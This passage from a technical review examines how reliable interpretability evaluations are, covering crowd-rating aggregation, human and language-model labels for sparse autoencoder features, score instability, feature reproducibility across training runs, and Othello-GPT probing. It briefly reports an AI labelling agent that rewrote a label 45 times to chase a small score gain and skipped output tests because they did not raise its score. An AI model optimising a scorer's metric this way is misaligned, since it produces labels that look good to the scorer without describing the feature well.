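| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | present | 0.15 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | present | 0.66 |

If two out of three workers see a lizard, a majority vote counts the lizard as present. A Bayesian estimate puts the chance that it is there at only 15 per cent, because lizards are rare and mistakes are common. The team found that the Bayesian method needed about a third as many ratings to overcome the workers' errors. Combined with a better way of choosing photographs, it cut the cost of a large study from about $90,000 to $2,160.

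The formula assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. If everyone misjudges a photograph of a salamander, three yes votes are no better evidence than one. The formula also needs a value for β, and the choice can change the results considerably. In one version, the team took β for each photograph from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image. For one of the two networks in the main study, the best explanation method's average correlation was 0.10 when β was fixed and 0.25 when it came from SigLIP. That method had itself used SigLIP to find its explanations, so the 0.25 may be inflated. The method also came first with the fixed β, but its lead over the runner-up was small enough to be due to chance.

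The team also compared the crowd workers with a more expert group, three of the paper's authors. Agreement among the crowd workers (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.40 in the ten-neuron test, and only 0.19 and 0.27 for the two networks in the main study. The three authors rated 150 photographs for each of the same ten neurons, and their kappa was 0.77.

This is the largest gap between experts and laypeople in any of these studies, but knowledge of neural networks probably explains little of it, because the raters only had to decide whether a photograph showed a lizard. The authors had reason to take care because they had a stake in the study, while the crowd workers earned five cents for about 15 seconds' work on each set of 15 photographs. Knowledge of the subject may matter more for harder concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers may favour simple explanations over ones that require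 specialist knowledge, and pooling their answers would not correct this.

### Rating how good an answer seems

People can also rate an explanation without checking it, and their ratings may not match how much it helps them. Participants in the Inception V1 experiments differed widely in how interpretable they found the synthetic images, although the images raised accuracy well above chance.

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a system that stores measurements of each component in a network, such as which kinds of image activate it. A language model looks up these records to answer questions like "which filters encode 'dog'?", where a filter is a unit in an image network. The study collected 612 ratings from 15 people with different levels of expertise, and the average scores for the system's answers were above 4 out of 5. The answers depend on which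 concepts the developers chose to measure. For GPT-2, a new list of concepts raised the number of known attention heads the system recognised from 3 to 13 out of 16.

The paper attributes these raters' low agreement to differences in strictness, but strictness cannot fully explain it. Kendall's W, the measure of agreement that was 0.26 and 0.08 in this study, depends only on the order in which each rater ranks the qualities, so it would not change if a stricter rater scored every quality half a point lower.

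The raters agreed even less than these values suggest, because W averages 1 divided by the number of raters, not 0, when people rank things at random. That average is about 0.07 for 15 raters and higher for fewer. A W of 0.08 is therefore roughly what chance would produce, and a W of 0.26 implies an average correlation of at most about 0.2 between two raters' rankings.

Raters seldom differed by more than one point, but this is almost inevitable when scores are high. Suppose that every rater ignores the answers and gives a 3 on 15 per cent of occasions, a 4 on 50 per cent and a 5 on 35 per cent, for an average of 4.2. Two such raters would still be within a point of each other about 90 per cent of the time, because they differ by more only when one gives a 3 and the other a 5.

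The raters may have been careful, and the figures low because the answers were all about equally good, which would produce many tied scores. Even then, the ratings could not show which answers were better, or whether experts and beginners valued different things.

The same paper has much better evidence that its system finds relevant components in an image classifier, from a test that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the system's answers. The researchers asked the system for the filters associated with a class, such as dogs, and amplified eight of them while the network processed a picture of something else. The network's answer changed to the chosen class in 76 per cent of trials, compared with 7 per cent when eight random filters were amplified.

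### Tasks that might require expertise

Experts were not measurably better than laypeople at predicting which image would activate a unit or how a covered patch would affect it. Agreement was much higher for experts when people checked photographs against a label, though differences in care and motivation could explain that. When people rated how good an answer seemed, experts and beginners may have differed in strictness, but their ratings were too similar to conclude much else.

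None of these studies compared the labels that experts and laypeople write for the same unit or their predictions about units in a language model, and none asked both groups to trace a circuit. Participants needed little technical knowledge for the tasks they were given, because the researchers supplied the images, the options or the wording. Someone writing a label has to think of the possibilities alone, and a person who has never heard of induction heads, for example, is unlikely to recognise one.

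## Humans and language models labelling sparse autoencoder features

An SAE may contain tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. The same model or another one then scores them. The labels and scores depend on the text collection, the choice of passages, the models that write and score the labels, and the SAE itself. Researchers have measured how much several of these factors matter.

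### How a language model writes and scores a label

The researcher runs a large collection of text through the model under study and records how active each feature is at each token. For each feature, a program picks out some passages, usually those with the highest activation, and marks the tokens where the feature was active. The researcher then gives these to an *explainer*, a language model instructed to describe what the passages have in common. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes one such prompt, with fifteen passages in which a feature was active on words like "round" and "circular". The resulting label described words for round or circular shapes.

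A *scorer*, which is also a language model, then receives the label and some other passages, but not the activations. Van der Ben and colleagues compare four scores:

- For *simulation*, the scorer predicts how active the feature will be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls.
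- For *detection*, the scorer says which passages activate the feature and which do not. A scorer that guesses gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.
- For *fuzzing*, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the label. Guessing again gives 0.5.
- For *purity*, the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept in the label. A program then ranks the passages by the feature's actual activation and checks whether those that express the concept come first.

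Purity uses a measure called average precision. Suppose three passages express the concept and rank first, second and fourth by activation. At each of these ranks, the program calculates the share of passages so far that express the concept, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The average precision is the mean of these shares, 0.92.

All four scores depend on the scorer as well as the label. A low score may mean that the label is wrong or that the scorer could not apply it.

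### Experts, an agent and a standard pipeline on 27 features

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of labels for the same 27 features of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. One set came from Delphi, EleutherAI's automated labelling software. Another came from an AI agent that could write test passages, amplify a feature to see how the output changed, and revise its label. Interpretability researchers wrote the third set using Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, where they could test their own prompts and amplify features.

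| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best label for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |

The experts seem to have done much worse, but they were not writing for the scorer. Their five criteria required a label to cover most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two short sentences, allow for edge cases and weak activations, state clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Detection and fuzzing do not measure whether a label describes an effect on the output, and a label with several qualifications may be harder for a scorer to apply.

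One feature responds to the phrase "so far". Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", and its detection score was 97.5 per cent. The expert's label said the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". It scored 59 per cent. Both labels cover "so far", and few randomly chosen passages would contain any of the other phrases, so the extra detail should have lowered the expert's score very little. The scorer probably had trouble applying the longer label.

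The scoring may also have favoured the automated labels, because Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, both wrote and scored them, and labels in its own style may have been easier for it to use. On the embedding score, which compares the meaning of the label and the passages, the experts' labels were less than two points behind the automated ones.

None of this shows that the experts' labels were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider them better, but they judged the labels by the criteria the experts had been asked to meet. One expert's label, about grammatical words in non-standard uses, had a detection score of 30.5 per cent, although the team reports that it was accurate in manual tests. A scorer that didn't understand the label would guess and get about 50 per cent, so the label must have led the scorer towards the wrong passages. Either the label was wrong about those passages or the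 scorer consistently misread it.

The team had started by checking Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of the SAE against the same five criteria. They judged that 19 of the labels (38 per cent) failed:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the feature was really about the output.
- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words for a feature that the team described in 14.
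- Two were factually wrong. One of these said "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

With only 50 labels, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 52 per cent. The figure also depends on whether the three unclear labels, which were technically correct, count as failures.

Some labels missed a feature's effect on the output, and the scores can miss it too. One expert wrote that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This label scored 55 per cent for detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5 per cent. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 per cent of the features they examined are better described by their output. Liu and colleagues found different input and output meanings for a much higher share of features. The two findings are compatible because a feature can have a good input label and still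 promote words with another meaning.

The agent could have found such effects by amplifying features, but it rarely did, because amplifying them didn't raise its detection or fuzzing score. In one run it reworded a label 45 times trying to get a two per cent improvement. The agent's labels came to resemble Delphi's as the team revised its instructions.

Liu and colleagues score their labelling agent separately for input and output. The output score rises as a label covers more of the words that the feature promotes, and falls if the label also covers words that the feature suppresses. The input score depends on how well the label distinguishes passages that activate the feature from passages on closely related subjects that don't. Labels that describe output can do well when the score measures output. On 100 features, the agent averaged 66.7 per cent for output, compared with 27.8 per cent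 for an earlier method that writes a label from the changes in word probabilities without revising it.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the scores may have a ceiling because some features have no clean one-sentence description. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6 per cent for features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activation, and 76.7 per cent for features where no token accounted for even a tenth. Each group had only five features, but the pattern is plausible. The experts' low scores are much weaker evidence for a ceiling, since the experts weren't trying to score highly. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result also beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the ceiling.

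### Changing one setting at a time

Parkhamchuk and Payne changed the interpreter, the instructions and the style of label all at once. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the SAE the same and changed one part of the labelling process at a time. They studied the language models Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a larger Swiss one, aiming for about 250 features in each experiment.

One experiment used text from four collections: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia and code from GitHub. Another drew ten passages at random from the 100 that activated each feature most strongly, and repeated this five times. Other tests compared two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and tried three paraphrases of each finished label. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

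The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for each score, with Pythia first and Apertus second. The ICC is close to 1 if features keep their scores when the setting changes. Researchers often regard values below 0.5 as poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
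| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing a label made little difference to simulation and detection scores. Changing the explainer mattered more, especially for purity and fuzzing scores. But when the text collection or the sample of passages changed, a feature's old score barely predicted its new one.

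Unstable labels are not the main cause of the variation in simulation scores. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced almost the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. The differences must therefore have come from the passages used to test the label. Checking only whether the labels agreed would not have revealed this variation.

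The tests were also small. For detection, the scorer judged ten activating and ten random passages, so each answer was worth 0.05. The standard deviation of detection scores across features within a single draw was also about 0.05. When features differ by only one answer, the ICC will be low even if the scorer rarely changes its answers. Fuzzing has a similar problem, because its average was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every experiment, barely above guessing. These low ICCs show that such short tests can't distinguish features, but longer tests might do better.

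The differences between draws were also partly systematic. The average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Two unrelated language models are unlikely to produce such similar sequences by chance. Each draw may have taken passages from the same positions in every feature's ranking. Whatever the cause, some of the apparent noise raised or lowered the scores of all features together, which would mislead someone comparing scores from two papers but not someone comparing features within one draw.

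The rankings of features also changed, which a uniform rise or fall in scores cannot explain. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from different draws, using Jaccard overlap relative to chance. For lists of k features drawn from N, chance overlap is about k / (2N − k). For simulation, the overlap was 0.82 times chance on Pythia and 0.97 times on Apertus, so two top tens typically had less than one feature in common. But after paraphrasing, the top tens for simulation and detection on Apertus had about nine features in common. Anyone who picks the "most interpretable" features from a single draw may be picking them almost at random.

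### Comparing SAE designs

Researchers often use these scores to argue that one SAE design produces more interpretable features than another. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the choice among three designs and how much from the labelling process. For simulation and purity, the text collection and the draw together accounted for 85 to 88 per cent of the variation, and the design for at most 3 per cent. The design's largest share was 15 per cent, for detection on Apertus. The labelling process accounted for more of the variation than the design did for every score on both models.

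For each score, the percentages for the five sources (text, draw, explainer, wording and design) add up to about 100, so they evidently leave out differences between features. The share for design could be small because the three designs are about equally good, rather than because the scores would miss a real difference.

For Apertus, drawing the passages in a different way changed the highest-scoring design's detection score by more than the gap between the designs. That design averaged 0.70 and the other two averaged 0.62, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, but it scored only 0.60 in the experiment with random draws.

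Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the scoring with several random draws and report the ICC or the overlap between top-ranked features. Their study used only one scorer and one layer of each language model, so the percentages may differ with other scorers or layers.

### Domain-specific features and noise

A feature's score might change between text collections even if the scoring is sound. If a feature responds to Wikipedia's citation style, a label based on computer code will be different and may be worse. The change in score would then reflect the network and the text, as with the BERT neuron that seemed to be about song titles.

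In one of the published examples, a Pythia feature received labels about bacteria and disease from the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, but its label from GitHub was about computer viruses. All four simulation scores were between 0.69 and 0.88. The feature may represent viruses or infection in general, in which case each label describes part of it.

Other sets of labels are harder to reconcile. One Apertus feature was given a label about headings when the text came from the Pile, physical properties when it came from C4, attributed statements when it came from Wikipedia, and assembly language when it came from GitHub. These labels have no obvious connection, yet their simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. A good score in one collection is therefore weak evidence that a label applies anywhere else.

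To separate the two explanations, van der Ben and colleagues compare scores on the Pile and C4. Both contain general web text, so features should behave similarly in them, but the scores still differed. The team concludes that much of the instability is sampling noise. The comparison is not decisive, because not all of the Pile is web text.

The random draws are better evidence because all five came from the same collection, so domain-specificity can't explain why simulation and purity had ICCs of about zero there. Changing the collection also changes the passages, which introduces some of the same noise. It is unclear how much of the variation between collections reflects real domain-specificity, because the two experiments chose their passages differently and their ICCs can't simply be subtracted. A clearer test would take several draws from each collection and check whether a feature's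 scores differ more between collections than within them.

The collection also determines which features get a score. Of the Pythia features in the experiment, 258 were active somewhere in the sample from the Pile and 215 in the sample from Wikipedia. Only 143 had ten activating passages in the Pile. Average scores from two collections may therefore describe partly different sets of features.

### Different features from different training runs

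So far, every interpreter has worked from the same dictionary of features. Two teams that train their own SAEs may not even have the same features to label.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how often this happens. They trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs received the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

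Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair them up. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it contributes to the reconstruction. An algorithm matched every feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other to make the average similarity between partners as high as possible, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

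By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. When the team trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

The overlap depends on the interpreter's choices. It fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for an older SAE design that penalises total activation than for a newer one that allows only a fixed number of active features. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used the older design and smaller dictionaries, and found more than 90 per cent overlap.

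Label scores do not reliably predict which features would reappear in another SAE. Features that appeared in more SAEs tended to have better labels, but some features without a counterpart also scored well. One, labelled as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865. The nearest feature in the other SAE was labelled as characters inside longer words and scored 0.56. A team with only that other SAE might not have found the first feature.

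Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting numbers. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared either in nearly all of the others or in almost none.

The unstable features, which almost never reappeared, also mattered less. The team switched off some of the stable features and four times as many unstable ones, because the unstable ones were active less often. Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions. The labels for unstable features were also more superficial, with 39 per cent containing the word "substring", compared with 11 per cent of the labels for stable features.

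The unstable features were not pure noise either, because as a group they occupied much the same region of the model's activity in every run. Each SAE divided that region differently, so two interpreters could report different features and both describe the region correctly, although neither could claim to have found the network's own units.

The amount of training data matters too. In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for two SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B:

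| Training tokens | Newer design (BatchTopK): shared with reference | Older design (ReLU): shared with reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The SAEs became good at reconstruction long before they learned the same features as the reference. Reconstructions from SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as those from SAEs trained on 500 million. Label scores did not indicate reproducibility, since they were sometimes higher with less data. They also depended on how the data was selected. Choosing unusually varied activations gave higher label scores than random sampling in 79 per cent of comparisons, but worse reconstructions.

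The dictionaries look much more alike under a looser definition. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 66.6 per cent of the newer design's features, though only 2.2 per cent met the 0.7 threshold. Partners found this way may be poor matches. In one moderately similar pair from the older design, one feature was labelled as medical words and the other as mathematical expressions, code and lists.

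These figures may still overstate how well features would reappear if an SAE were trained again from a different random seed. In two of the three feature pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both features have the same index number in their dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random numbers, so they probably started from the same ones. Paulo and Belrose make a similar point about a published collection of SAEs that all began from one random seed, which probably made their features easier to match.

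Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, SAEs trained on part of the data will recover the same features as SAEs trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that only one set of features is best. Paulo and Belrose's results give reason to doubt that both assumptions hold in practice, because their SAEs were trained on the same data and still learned different features.

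### Agreement between human and model scorers

Several studies report that language models score labels much as people do. Jin and colleagues asked three people to repeat the labelling and scoring for 30 features. Each person read the passages that activated a feature most strongly, wrote a label, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. On average, 97.3 per cent of each person's 450 predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model.

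Kappa can be low even when the match rate is high, if nearly all the answers fall in the same category. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which covers another subject, three experts agreed 92.6 per cent of the time, but kappa was 0.067.

This probably did not happen in the study by Jin and colleagues, although they do not report kappa. In the test they print for the feature about round shapes, five of the 15 passages clearly mention something round. If people and the model each said yes to a third of all passages, chance agreement would be about 56 per cent, and kappa would be about 0.94.

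A language model can therefore replace a person in this task, at least for fairly simple labels. The people also wrote their own labels, so the agreement covers more than the final predictions. But the people and the model worked from the same 15 top passages, and any peculiarity in those passages would have affected both. The instructions also asked for labels as short and simple as possible. The experts in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison wrote labels with more qualifications, and a scorer that matches people on simple labels may fail on those.

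Agreement is lower when the question is harder. In Liu and colleagues' study, a language model's pass or fail decisions on the 40 explanations matched one researcher's 95.0 per cent of the time and the other's 92.5 per cent. But on a larger set of explanations, it agreed with a second language model only 80.4 per cent of the time. The 40 explanations may have been easier to judge because they included some chosen for their high or low scores. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* reports a kappa between people and language models of 0.75 for the quality of a final description, but 0.48 for whether a proposed experiment was sound.

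Matching people on single passages also does not guarantee a reliable ranking. When Jin and colleagues turned the predictions into a score for each feature, the correlation between human and model scores averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people. With 15 passages per feature, one different answer changes a score by almost seven percentage points. Four of the five SAE designs in the main comparison differed by far less, scoring between 0.912 and 0.924, with the team's own design first. When the team trained each of those four designs five times, all four averaged 0.93.

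## Othello-GPT and the choice of concepts

Interpreters in the labelling studies chose words for a unit after seeing what activated it, but an interpreter using a probe has to choose the concepts first. In one well-known case, researchers probed the same small network with two sets of categories and reached opposite conclusions about how it stores information.

The network plays Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares far away.

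Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only a list of the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memory alone could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the team removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four opening moves.

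### Black, white or empty

To find out whether the model's activations encoded the state of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A non-linear probe has an extra layer, which lets it combine activations in more complicated ways. The table gives the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached at any layer of the model.

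| Probe | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on the trained network than on the untrained one, while the non-linear probes were nearly perfect. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board and the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

The researchers also tested whether the model used this information. They picked a square and adjusted the model's activations step by step until the non-linear probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Across 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked just as well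 on boards that could never arise in a real game.

### Mine or theirs

Nanda writes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that he doubted the conclusion because he expected networks to store features as directions that a linear probe could read. He also suspected that the non-linear probe was doing part of the calculation itself. Chris Olah had predicted that the model had an underlying linear code, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the code was truly non-linear.

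Nanda noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One neuron responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Black normally plays the odd moves, so in both cases the disc on E2 belongs to the player about to move and the disc on D1 belongs to the opponent.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes on the same network with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". These are the highest accuracies at any layer:

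| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

With the new labels, the simpler probe slightly outperformed the more complicated one. Wattenberg co-wrote both papers, so at least one person who had expected a non-linear code helped publish the evidence for a linear one.

### Why a linear probe cannot read the colours

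The two sets of labels are closely related. For a disc on a given square, let s be +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then:

c = s × t

| Owner of the disc | Player to move | s | t | c | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
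| Player to move | White | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| Opponent | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| Opponent | White | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

Suppose the network stores s and t as two directions, and a linear probe classifies a disc as black whenever as + bt + d is above zero, for fixed numbers a, b and d. To get both black rows right, a + b + d and −a − b + d must both be positive. Their sum is 2d, so d must be positive. To get both white rows right, a − b + d and −a + b + d must both be negative. Their sum is also 2d, so d must be negative too, and no choice of numbers satisfies both conditions.

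If the four rows are equally common, c is uncorrelated with s and with t, so the best-fitting linear probe gives s and t no weight. The probe can still identify empty squares, which make up about half the board when averaged over a game. A probe that got every empty square right and guessed the colour of each disc would be correct about three quarters of the time, which is almost exactly the accuracy Nanda and colleagues measured.

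A non-linear probe can recover the colour easily:

c = max(0, s + t) + max(0, −s − t) − 1

The extra layer in Li and colleagues' probe was made of units that compute this kind of maximum, so two of them would be enough. Nanda conjectured that the probe had learned something like this, reading who owned the disc and whose turn it was and then combining the two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises the concern that the probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board in the original experiment.

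The algebra also implies that linear probes for colour should work when limited to one player's turns, since t is then constant. Nanda trained separate probes on odd and even moves, and both were nearly perfect. The two probes were also nearly negatives of each other, as they should be if c equals s on black's turns and −s on white's.

However, the result depended on the network as well as on the interpreter's labels. The algebra does not determine which labels suit the network, because the formula works equally well in reverse (s = c × t). If Othello-GPT had stored colours, linear probes would have succeeded with "black" and "white" and failed with "mine" and "yours".

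### What the interventions can decide

Nanda and colleagues repeated the editing experiment with their linear probes. Instead of adjusting the activations step by step, they added a single direction, such as "mine", at every layer. They also tried erasing discs. These are the average numbers of errors over 1,000 test cases:

| Edit | No intervention | Non-linear probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
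| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two methods worked about equally well for changing a disc's colour because both teams were making the same change to the board. The player to move stays the same during the edit, so turning a black disc white also changes its owner. The low error rates confirm that the model uses this information, but not whether it stores it as colours or as owners. The better argument that it stores owners is that adding one fixed direction was enough, without a search for the right adjustment.

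One reading of this history is that findings about a network are always relative to the interpreter's concepts. Nanda and colleagues partly support this view. They warn of "projecting our preconceptions" and imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, and the second may be more natural because the law of gravity uses the square. On this reading, Li and colleagues' measurements were correct. Linear probes do fail to read colours from Othello-GPT, and Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the earlier ones.

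The other reading is that one vocabulary fits the network better and researchers can find out which. Several findings about Othello-GPT support this. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. Describing Nanda's neuron in terms of colour takes two descriptions, one for odd moves and one for even, but describing it in terms of owners takes only one. The rules of Othello also support this reading, because swapping the colours of all the discs and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged.

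A more direct test would change only the model's record of whose turn it is. If the model stores whether each piece belongs to the player about to move, its predicted moves should stay the same. If it stores each piece's colour and combines that with the turn, it should start predicting the other player's moves.

The second reading seems better supported. Nanda's expectations clearly affected what he looked for, but they did not guarantee the result, because his probes could have failed. The general claim that networks store features linearly is harder to test. If a linear probe fails, a believer can always say that the interpreter chose the wrong labels, as turned out to be true with Othello-GPT.

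A vocabulary can also fit well without describing everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked late in the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several ways of finding legal moves, some of which don't need the full board.

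### Later tests of Othello models

Other researchers have found the same linear code in different networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeed even in a one-layer model. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained some models on a single variant of the game and others on more than one. Linear probes could read who owned each disc in every variant, though less accurately in the models trained on more than one. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses linear probes and SAEs to study how Othello-GPT handles rule violations.

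Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the list of moves without tracking which discs had changed colour. He trained classifiers on simple facts about the moves, such as who placed a disc on a square and how long ago, but gave them no information about later colour changes. A probe's accuracy is evidence that the model tracks those changes only if it is higher than the classifiers' accuracy.

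Garg then calculated how much of the distance between the floor and a perfect score each probe covered:

share covered = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy | Floor | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 0.745 | 0.80 | −30% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 0.892 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.986 | 0.81 | 92% |

The linear probe for colours did worse than a classifier that didn't use the model's activations. The linear probe for owners closed nearly all of the gap between that classifier and perfect accuracy. The evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the board is therefore much stronger when pieces are labelled by owner than by colour.

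The non-linear probe for colours scored well below the 98.7 per cent that Nanda and colleagues report, probably because Garg trained his probes on much less data. A non-linear probe trained on the same amount of data reached 0.985 for owners, which suggests that colours were harder to read because the probe had to learn the multiplication.

The interpreter also chooses the floor. When the classifiers were given only the move number and the square's position, the floor for colours fell to 0.62, and the non-linear probe covered 72 per cent of the distance instead of 45. Garg notes that a classifier that roughly estimated the changes in colour would raise the floor. This choice matters less for the linear probe for owners, which covered 96 per cent of the distance with the lower floor and 92 per cent with the higher one.

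### A new vocabulary for GPT-2's attention heads

Changing the list of concepts also had a large effect in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its system describes each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small with concepts from a fixed list. The first list had 48 concepts for surface features of text, such as nouns, verbs, grammatical subjects, punctuation and rare words. The team measured how strongly each head's attention correlated with each concept in 3,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

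To check the descriptions, the team used 16 heads whose roles earlier researchers had worked out. Some were induction heads, and others helped the model choose which person's name should complete a sentence. A head counted as recovered if its main concept matched its known role with a correlation above 0.30. The first list recovered 3 of the 16.

The team then switched to four concepts that describe where a head attends:

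- the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one
- the indirect object of a sentence
- the previous token
- the current token

This list recovered 13 of the 16. The three heads it missed have roles that none of the four concepts captures.

The improvement is partly circular, because the new concepts came from the same research that had identified the known heads. The first concept on the list, for example, is what induction heads do, so researchers using the list should find those heads. They couldn't describe them with a list of parts of speech. The team also added repeated sequences and sentence templates to the test texts, of the kinds that earlier researchers had used to find these heads. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the texts rather than the concepts.

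The score also counts only the known heads that the list recovers, so a list that gave the same labels to most of the other 128 heads could score just as well, even if many were wrong.

Interventions give mixed support for the new descriptions. On four measures of behaviour, ablating heads that the system retrieved had 2 to 4.5 times the effect of ablating random heads. The team also used a form of activation patching to test which heads restored the model's preference for the correct name. Seven retrieved heads restored 3.7 per cent of it, compared with about 5 per cent for seven random heads and 11.7 per cent for seven heads that earlier researchers identified. When the team retrieved heads using only the part of each description that contains the concepts, those heads were not significantly better than random heads at this task.

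In Othello-GPT, the new labels led to a simpler intervention that worked. For GPT-2, most of the evidence for the new list is that it matches what earlier interpreters found. The paper recommends testing a list of concepts on a few components with known roles before using it on a whole network. This test can reveal a poor list, as it did here, but only if someone has already interpreted part of the network. It also favours concepts that suit the kinds of heads researchers already know about.

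## Two rival algorithms for networks that multiply group elements

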